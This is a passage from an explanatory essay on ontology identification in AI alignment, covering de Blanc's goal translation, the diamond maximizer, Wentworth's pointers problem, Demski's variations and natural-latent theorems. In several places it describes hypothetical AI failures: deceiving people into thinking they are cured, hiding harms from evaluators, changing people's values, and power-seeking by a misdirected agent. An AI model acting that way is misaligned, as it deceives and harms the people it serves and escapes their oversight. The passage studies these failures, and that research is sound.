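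Independent researchers have examined two published methods that also look for several explanations of the same data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, used images that paired a handwritten digit with a vehicle. In training, 0 always came with a car and 1 with a truck, so a program could classify the images by either. Both methods use unlabelled images to find a second rule:

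- D-BAT looks for a rule that disagrees with the first on every unlabelled image. It worked best when those images always reversed the pairing.
- DivDis looks for a rule whose answers are statistically independent of the first's. It worked best when the pairing was random.

With less suitable unlabelled images, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. On other image sets, using the second-best type of neural network or pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Looking for more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement. Benoit and colleagues did not test ACE, but their results suggest that finding the intended extension may depend heavily on which new situations the agent happens to see first.

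Even with the right candidates, the agent has to ask a question people can answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot that identifies which features its teacher has conveyed poorly, asks the teacher to choose between options that differ in those features, and explains what each question is about. In simulation, targeting questions this way did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, targeting and explanations each significantly improved the reward the robot learned, and they worked better together.

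### Why a translated goal cannot meet a new requirement

Translation preserves an old goal, but it can't add a preference the goal never contained. Suppose φ maps both "over bridge b, barriers shut" and "over bridge b, barriers open" to the one old state for that route. Both then score −3,300, which beats the alternative's −4,000, so the planner might predict the closure accurately and still send cyclists to the shut barriers.

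If φ gives two new states the same distribution over old states, then U₁ gives them the same utility, whatever U is. In the five-square corridor, the utility of the middle square is always about the average of its neighbours' utilities, so no translated goal can make it the single best place to stand. Someone who wants the agent to stand exactly in the middle has to specify that in terms of the new model, because the old corridor had four squares and no middle one.

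Each new state's utility is an average of old states' utilities, so no new state can score lower than the worst old one. If the new model includes collapsed bridges and the old model had nothing so bad, the translated goal will assign those collapses too high a utility.

The map can sometimes produce the right behaviour anyway. If the old model had a state for waiting at a red light, φ might match a shut barrier with that state, since the cyclist stands still in both. The planner would then avoid barriers as much as it avoids red lights. But it would be applying an old preference to a new case, which is correct only if the owners dislike the two equally.

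Concept extrapolation can do more, because the person's answer is new information. Before the planner knew about openings, a route that was short in metres was usually also short in minutes. An opening adds minutes but not metres, so the planner could ask the owners which they meant by "short". If they answer "minutes", and cyclists ride 250 metres a minute, a six-minute wait counts as an extra 1,500 metres. The route over bridge b then scores −4,800, and the planner chooses the alternative, which scores −4,000.

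That works because avoiding a wait was already one possible meaning of the old goal. If the owners instead want to keep crowds of cyclists from blocking the pavement beside the barrier, neither "metres" nor "minutes" expresses it. They have to add that requirement themselves, using concepts from the new model.

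## Finding what a goal refers to in an unfamiliar model

De Blanc's map needs a list of states for each model, and a learned model may not come with one. It may be a program whose predictions people can check but whose inner workings they can't read. To give an AI system a goal about the world, its designers would have to find which parts of that program represent the things they care about. This problem is called ontology identification.

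### The diamond maximizer

Researchers often discuss the problem through a thought experiment called the diamond maximizer, an agent that turns as much matter as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the example avoids arguments about what people value. The agent's goal is still hard to write down, even if the agent has unlimited computing power.

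AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal, considers every computer program that could predict its sensor readings from its actions. To make it maximise diamonds instead of reward, designers would need a rule that takes any of these programs and works out how many diamonds will exist after a given action.

The designers understand what the programs' outputs mean, because each output is a prediction of, say, the next camera image. But a program can arrive at that prediction in any way at all. Here are three programs that might predict the same images:

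- The first tracks the position of every atom near the camera. Designers could count the diamonds if they knew how it stored atoms.
- The second is a gigantic table listing the next image for every possible history. No part of it represents a diamond.
- The third simulates a different universe, where a civilisation evolves and tries to predict the images. Designers would have to find the civilisation, decode its members' thoughts and hope that somebody there had counted the diamonds.

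A rule written for the first program fails on the other two, and all three are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over another. Wentworth and Lorell credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising the general point that models with very different internal structures can make exactly the same predictions.

An agent can run into this problem just by finding a more efficient way to represent what it already knows, without discovering any new physics. For example, the route planner's representation changes this way when engineers replace its map with a model learned from location traces.

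### An agent that believes only in atoms

The designers could rule out unreadable programs by allowing only one kind of hypothesis. Suppose they know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build an agent whose every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom is an object with a type and a list of the atoms bonded to it, and carbon is type 6. The designers can now easily write the goal as a count of the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. Assume also that the agent knows where its camera is in each simulated universe and how simulated light becomes camera data.

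The real universe does not consist of classical atoms, and eventually the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe directly. But classical atoms can form a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest atomic hypothesis that fits the evidence is therefore a universe containing an enormous computer that runs this simulation and controls what the camera sees.

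The agent can now predict its camera images very well. But in its model, the diamonds on Earth are patterns in the computer's memory and contain no type-6 objects, so they don't count. The only diamonds it counts are in the imagined universe outside the simulation. Suppose one action would create a million tonnes of diamond on Earth, while another has a one-in-a-billion chance of adding a single atom to a diamond in the outer universe. The agent takes the second, because the first adds nothing to its count.

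One reply is that such an agent never has an ontological crisis. If its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its utility function are both fixed and use the same concepts, it never abandons its ontology. It models new evidence using the old concepts, as this agent does with its atomic computer, or its predictions get worse because its hypotheses can't accommodate the evidence. The utility function remains well defined in both cases.

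This is true of agents with that design, but it doesn't help the designers. Their goal still returns a number for every state, but it no longer refers to the diamonds they had in mind. The failure would be hard to notice, because nothing crashes and the predictions stay accurate. It could also be dangerous, because an agent that cares only about something very unlikely to exist may still gather as much power as it can, in case the thing exists and the agent gets a chance to affect it. The reply also doesn't cover systems like the route planner, whose engineers replace the model and keep the old goal.

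A less restrictive language for hypotheses might work better. It could describe objects, causes and categories without specifying the basic physics. Designers would hope that the best model of the world already contained a category for diamonds, which they could then search for in two ways.

To find what "diamond" refers to in an unfamiliar model, designers could search by description, looking for things that each bond to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedron. A program could repeat this search whenever the model changed. Designers could also search by cause, looking for whatever produces pictures of diamonds. Either search can return several answers, because several structures in the model may fit the description, and a diamond, a camera and a printer all help to produce a picture of a diamond.

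### Is carbon-14 carbon?

Suppose the search works, and the agent redefines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, together with the electrons around it. The agent then learns about neutrons. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, so it can form diamonds, but it is heavier and radioactive. Half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

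The original goal used the word "carbon" before anyone had distinguished carbon-12 from carbon-14. The definition "six protons" includes carbon-14 and "six protons and six neutrons" excludes it, but both fit every example the designers had considered. Carbon-14 would do for a while if they wanted diamonds for their hardness, but not if they wanted the diamonds to last a million years. The agent can know all the physics and still not know which definition to use, because the choice depends on what the diamonds are for.

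The word "person" raises similar questions. Most of our moral habits concern whole human beings. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, which have a similar brain structure to ours but a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Someone might choose a definition for the technical purpose of making an old word work in a new model, and thereby decide how much chimpanzees count morally.

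Part of the problem can still be purely technical. Designers can ask how an agent should redefine carbon in a world where carbon-12 is the only kind. An agent that could redefine carbon this way would find the clear cases and could then flag carbon-14 as a case for someone else to decide.

### Asking the programmers

The agent could ask its programmers, whose answer would give it information that its old goal and new physics don't contain. Asking them is better than averaging the candidate definitions. An agent that gave each definition of carbon equal weight would value a carbon-14 diamond half as much as an ordinary one, which might be wrong whatever the programmers meant. Asking matters most when the definitions call for different plans.

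But the agent has to find the programmers before it can ask them. If its goal describes them as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it will have the same trouble identifying programmers as it has identifying diamonds. The agent that believes only in atoms would be worse off, because in its model the people who built it are part of the simulation.

Asking the programmers is still useful, because it replaces many identification problems with one. "Programmer" may be easier to locate than most terms, since the agent can look for whatever caused its own code to exist. The designers would have to get this term right before the agent's model changed. In today's software, identifying the people in charge is rarely a problem. The route planner's owners are whoever can log in to a particular account, and that stays true when engineers replace the map, unless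 someone steals the password.

### People value things in their own models

The diamond maximizer's designers can at least start from a formal definition. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values are harder to locate because they depend on latent variables in people's models of the world. A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers but never observes directly. For example, people infer trees, cars and other people's moods from the light and sound they receive.

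Wentworth represents a person as an agent that chooses actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function u. The inputs to u are high-level things in the person's model, and some may not exist, since a person can care whether ghosts are happy. The inputs can't be the person's *estimates*, because people want their friends to be happy and not just to look happy. They also can't be a complete physical description of the world, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

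If an AI system built to help this person plans with the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes, but a better model may have nothing that corresponds to the inputs of u.

Wentworth describes what might happen if designers ignore this. Suppose an AI system shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they see news pictures of mass graves, but they don't notice a genocide that isn't in the pictures. The system could learn that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict what each action would do. Some actions might not fit their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit a premodern person's.

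Watching what people do can't settle the matter either. Suppose your utility is f + cs, where f is your friend's happiness, s is the happiness of a stranger you can never affect, and c is how much you care about the stranger. You would make the same choices whether c was 0, 1 or 100, so no amount of observation could reveal c.

#### Demski's variations

Abram Demski separates several problems that people tend to discuss under this name. Wentworth's main concern is that an AI system may not share people's ontology. Demski adds that people can't evaluate a whole world even by their own standards, so somebody has to define what a better evaluation would be. Many utility functions also fit the same behaviour, and Armstrong has argued that preferring simple ones doesn't identify the right one. Finally, a system that is supposed to serve people's values might find it easier to change those values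 than to serve them.

Demski's example of differing ontologies is depression. People treat it as one condition with many symptoms. Suppose an AI system instead models a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single variable behind them. It may know more than people do about how to help, but "reduce depression" doesn't refer to anything in its model. It could convince people they were cured, which would be a disaster, or it could go back to people's cruder model and waste what it knows.

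Wentworth looks for a translation between the two models. Demski points out that there may be no good translation and suggests that the system should instead use models that, *according to people's own beliefs*, track the things they care about. For example, a patient can believe that a psychiatrist judges depression better than the patient does, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. Under this standard, the system's estimate has to follow the truth as people conceive of it. If it only had to agree with people's estimates, the system could succeed by deceiving them.

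This standard is attractive because it lets people benefit from a model they don't share, but they need good reasons for their trust. Patients can look at a psychiatrist's training and record of treatment, and people would need something comparable for an AI system whose theory they couldn't follow.

If there are no ghosts, a system might just ignore the part of u that refers to them. Demski describes a harder case, in which people justify honesty and hard work as ways of pleasing their ancestors' ghosts. They would find something to believe after they stopped believing in ghosts, but beforehand they might not trust how they would react and might want help thinking it through. Their past behaviour would be a poor guide, because someone who lights incense for ghosts may also do it out of custom or because they like the smell, and only some of those reasons survive the discovery that ghosts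 don't exist. One critic of Demski's post is less worried, because most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, and someone who stops believing in ghosts will still protect their family.

### Could a program find the right concepts by itself?

Some alignment researchers have tried to show that fully automatic ontology identification would be suspiciously powerful. They imagine a vault with a diamond in it, a program that predicts what the vault's cameras will see, and a question with a yes-or-no answer: "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can answer it perfectly in a set of easy cases. An automatic identifier uses those answers, together with the predictor's internal calculations, to produce a *reporter* that answers the question in other cases. The reporter has to meet two conditions:

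1. It never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no".
2. It correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

The second condition is stronger than it looks because the process can be repeated. Any new "yes" must be correct, so the researchers can add that case to the easy set and run the identifier again. If they can always find a predictor whose calculations support another step, the process stops only when it has answered every case.

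This seems too good to be true, because some cases depend on what people value. Suppose a robot surgeon rearranges a dog's molecules into an exact mirror image of the dog. Every organ looks normal, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves. Someone who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules would call the operation a success. But turning the dog around is harmless, and so is making a mirror image of the diamond. A program has to know what people want from a healthy dog to recognize that "healthy" shouldn't be extended to the mirrored one. The training data consisted only of factual answers, so it is unclear where that knowledge came from.

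Critics answered that most of the result comes from the argument's assumptions that every case has a true answer and that a suitable predictor can always be found. They also pointed out that the original question was meant to cover only unambiguous cases. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" when somebody grinds the diamond to dust. A planning program needs only one plan under which the diamond is clearly safe, so it can avoid the doubtful cases without resolving them.

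The researchers replied that a reporter must also know when to stop, and that this again depends on values. For example, nothing about the mirrored dog looks doubtful to someone who hasn't heard of mirror-image molecules. They acknowledged that they had no formal proof of impossibility.

The argument shows how much a perfect guarantee would require. It was also suspected to hold for a much weaker guarantee, but this seems doubtful. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a false "yes", there would be only a 37% chance of completing 100 rounds without one. A useful identifier could therefore exist without becoming an oracle, as long as people checked its answers and didn't extend them indefinitely.

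### Natural latents

Another approach is to ask which concepts are *certain* to have a counterpart in someone else's model. Wentworth and Lorell answer this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They define two conditions:

- *Mediation*: a latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value. Once you know the variable, seeing X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
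- *Redundancy*: a latent variable is redundant if you can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones. Bob adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are redundant because anyone can read them off either picture. They also mediate because the two sets of purple lines are independent.

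#### Why one variable must determine the other

The main theorem is that any mediating variable determines every redundant one. The exact case has a short proof if the redundant variable L takes discrete values, such as "open" and "shut".

Since L is redundant, L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Let M be any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Choose a possible value m of M, and let p be the probability that L = v when M = m. For L to equal v, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must both equal v. Each does so with probability p. They are also independent given m, because X₁ and X₂ are, so the probability that both equal v is p × p. But this is the probability that L = v, which is p. Therefore

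p = p²,

and p is either 0 or 1. The probabilities of all the values of L add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1. Anyone who knows M can therefore work out L.

It follows that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable is sure to determine it, as long as his mediates between X₁ and X₂. The converse is also true. Bob might use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ always mediates between itself and X₂, or he might use X₂. To be sure of recovering her variable in both cases, Alice needs one that can be worked out from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

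#### Two cameras at the bridge

Suppose the route planner has a camera on each side of bridge b. Both cameras show whether the barriers are shut, which they are 10% of the time. Each camera also shows a pigeon half the time, independently of the barriers and of the other camera. The state of the barriers is a natural latent because either image reveals it and the images are otherwise independent.

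Now suppose a learned model describes the scene with an unlabelled code:

| Code | Barriers | Pigeon at the first camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shut | Yes |
| 2 | Shut | No |
| 3 | Open | Yes |
| 4 | Open | No |

The code mediates between the images and determines the state of the barriers, as the theorem requires. Engineers can discover that codes 1 and 2 mean "shut" by looking at the images that go with each code. They couldn't do that for the lamp in a closed room, where de Blanc's method failed, because no observation reveals whether the lamp is on.

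Suppose the model instead used a single code for both 2 and 3. Given that code, the barriers are shut with probability 0.1. The two images always agree about the barriers, so both show them shut with probability 0.1. If the images were independent given the code, that probability would be 0.01. The merged code therefore fails to mediate, and a model that relied on it would be worse at predicting one camera's image from the other's.

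#### The approximate result

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let H(L | M) be the average uncertainty about L that remains after learning M, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Let ε_med be the amount that X₁ and X₂ still reveal about each other once you know M, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about L that either observation leaves. Then

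H(L | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

The worked example is a coin with an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same again. The tosses are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. Knowing the second result leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first result, roughly the same as for one toss of a coin that lands heads 98.4% of the time.

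A weaker, *stochastic* form of redundancy allows some uncertainty about the latent variable to remain, provided that each of the two observations reveals nearly everything about it that they reveal together. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a stricter, deterministic one does too. They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in 2025, but Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, report finding a fatal flaw after working through it for about 20 hours.

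In August 2026, Lorell used language models to produce a new proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. It shows that the stricter variable's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. Others soon reduced the factor to 96, which is still too large for many purposes. With a stochastic error of 0.01 bits, it guarantees only that the stricter variable's error is at most 0.96 bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit. Numerical tests suggest that the true factor is close to 2.

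A related theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, covers whole systems of latent variables. For example, data points might form clusters, and the clusters might form groups. The theory scores each way of organising such a model. If two models have perfect scores, they must agree on each variable taken together with the more general variables above it. A single natural latent is a simple special case.

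### Do human values meet the conditions?

If an AI system's variables mediate between two observations, the theorem implies that they determine any human concept that is redundant, meaning that it can be inferred from either observation alone. The concept doesn't have to mediate between the observations itself. For example, two letters from a friend may both mention the same holiday, so friendship doesn't explain everything they have in common. But if either letter is enough to show that the writer is a friend, any variable that fully explains the connection between the letters must contain that information.

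Many values fail even this test for some observations. A photograph of a smiling face doesn't show whether the person is happy, but a week of their diary or a long talk with their sister might come close to showing it. If the person is a stranger you will never meet, none of your own observations would be enough, although other people's might be.

*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, argues that the standard examples of natural latents are gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and too rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Its proposed test cases include monogamy and consciousness. Readers suggested others. One doubted that "chair" is natural, since stools and airline seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another suggested "honesty" and asked whether someone who sets an ant trap is being dishonest to the ants. A third observed that an ambush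 in war deceives people but seems different from a false surrender. For words like "honesty", part of the meaning is a judgment about whether the behaviour is acceptable, and two agents could predict the same events but judge them differently.

The theory also leaves the carbon-14 question open. If X₁ and X₂ are two chemical tests, carbon-12 and carbon-14 give the same results and belong to one category, but if X₁ and X₂ are two measurements of mass, the isotopes belong to different categories. Both ways of categorizing them are natural latents for their own observations, so somebody still has to decide which observations matter.

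The guarantee has two more limits. It requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, but people want advanced AI systems partly because those systems predict better than they do. The guarantee therefore applies most directly to ordinary matters on which people and the AI already agree. It also establishes only that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists. Engineers can find that function by inspection when there are four codes, but it could be too complicated to find when there are thousands of unlabelled numbers.

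More broadly, Wentworth and Lorell hope that many kinds of mind learning about the same world will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts as people, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, Lorell accepts that the hypothesis fails if human concepts turn out to be "importantly unnatural". The theorems therefore can't settle whether the hypothesis is true, and it needs to be tested.

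### Evidence that models share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell think the existing evidence is strong. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do most of the work of finding possible meanings beforehand. Neural networks seem to contain representations of many concepts that people recognise. Engineers can successfully merge parts of different networks, and a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations.

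These networks might agree because they learn from the same kinds of data. People took the photographs, wrote the text and chose what to record. The best-known examples of agreement are also simple image features, such as edges and curves, which different networks are likely to learn because they are close to the mathematically best way of encoding a picture. These examples are therefore weak evidence that networks would agree on a concept such as loyalty.

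For many practical purposes, though, shared human data is an advantage. The route planner's owners care about barriers and cycle tracks, and a model trained on human descriptions of cities probably represents both. The objection is more serious for a system that learns mainly from instruments or from its own experiments, because its data may not reflect the distinctions people care about.

A word can also have a meaning that models share but people don't. For example, "lack" signalled brevity to Gemma and Gemini but not to people. Both models come from Google, so this may reflect their shared history more than a general tendency.

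Even if a model has the right concept, people may not be able to isolate it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) uses known concepts to test methods that divide a network's internal activity into separate features. Each feature usually responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Changing a single feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised conditions, so a feature that detects a concept well can still be a poor way to control it.

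This matters when attaching a goal to part of a learned model. Suppose the planner's engineers find a feature that is active whenever the barriers at bridge b are shut. Checking it against both cameras would test it only as a detector, so they should also change it artificially and see what else changes in the model's predictions. If the model then also predicts heavy rain or an empty road, the feature isn't a clean representation of the barriers. And if the concept is spread over many features, a penalty attached to only one could leave the planner free to send cyclists to shut barriers that the others represent.
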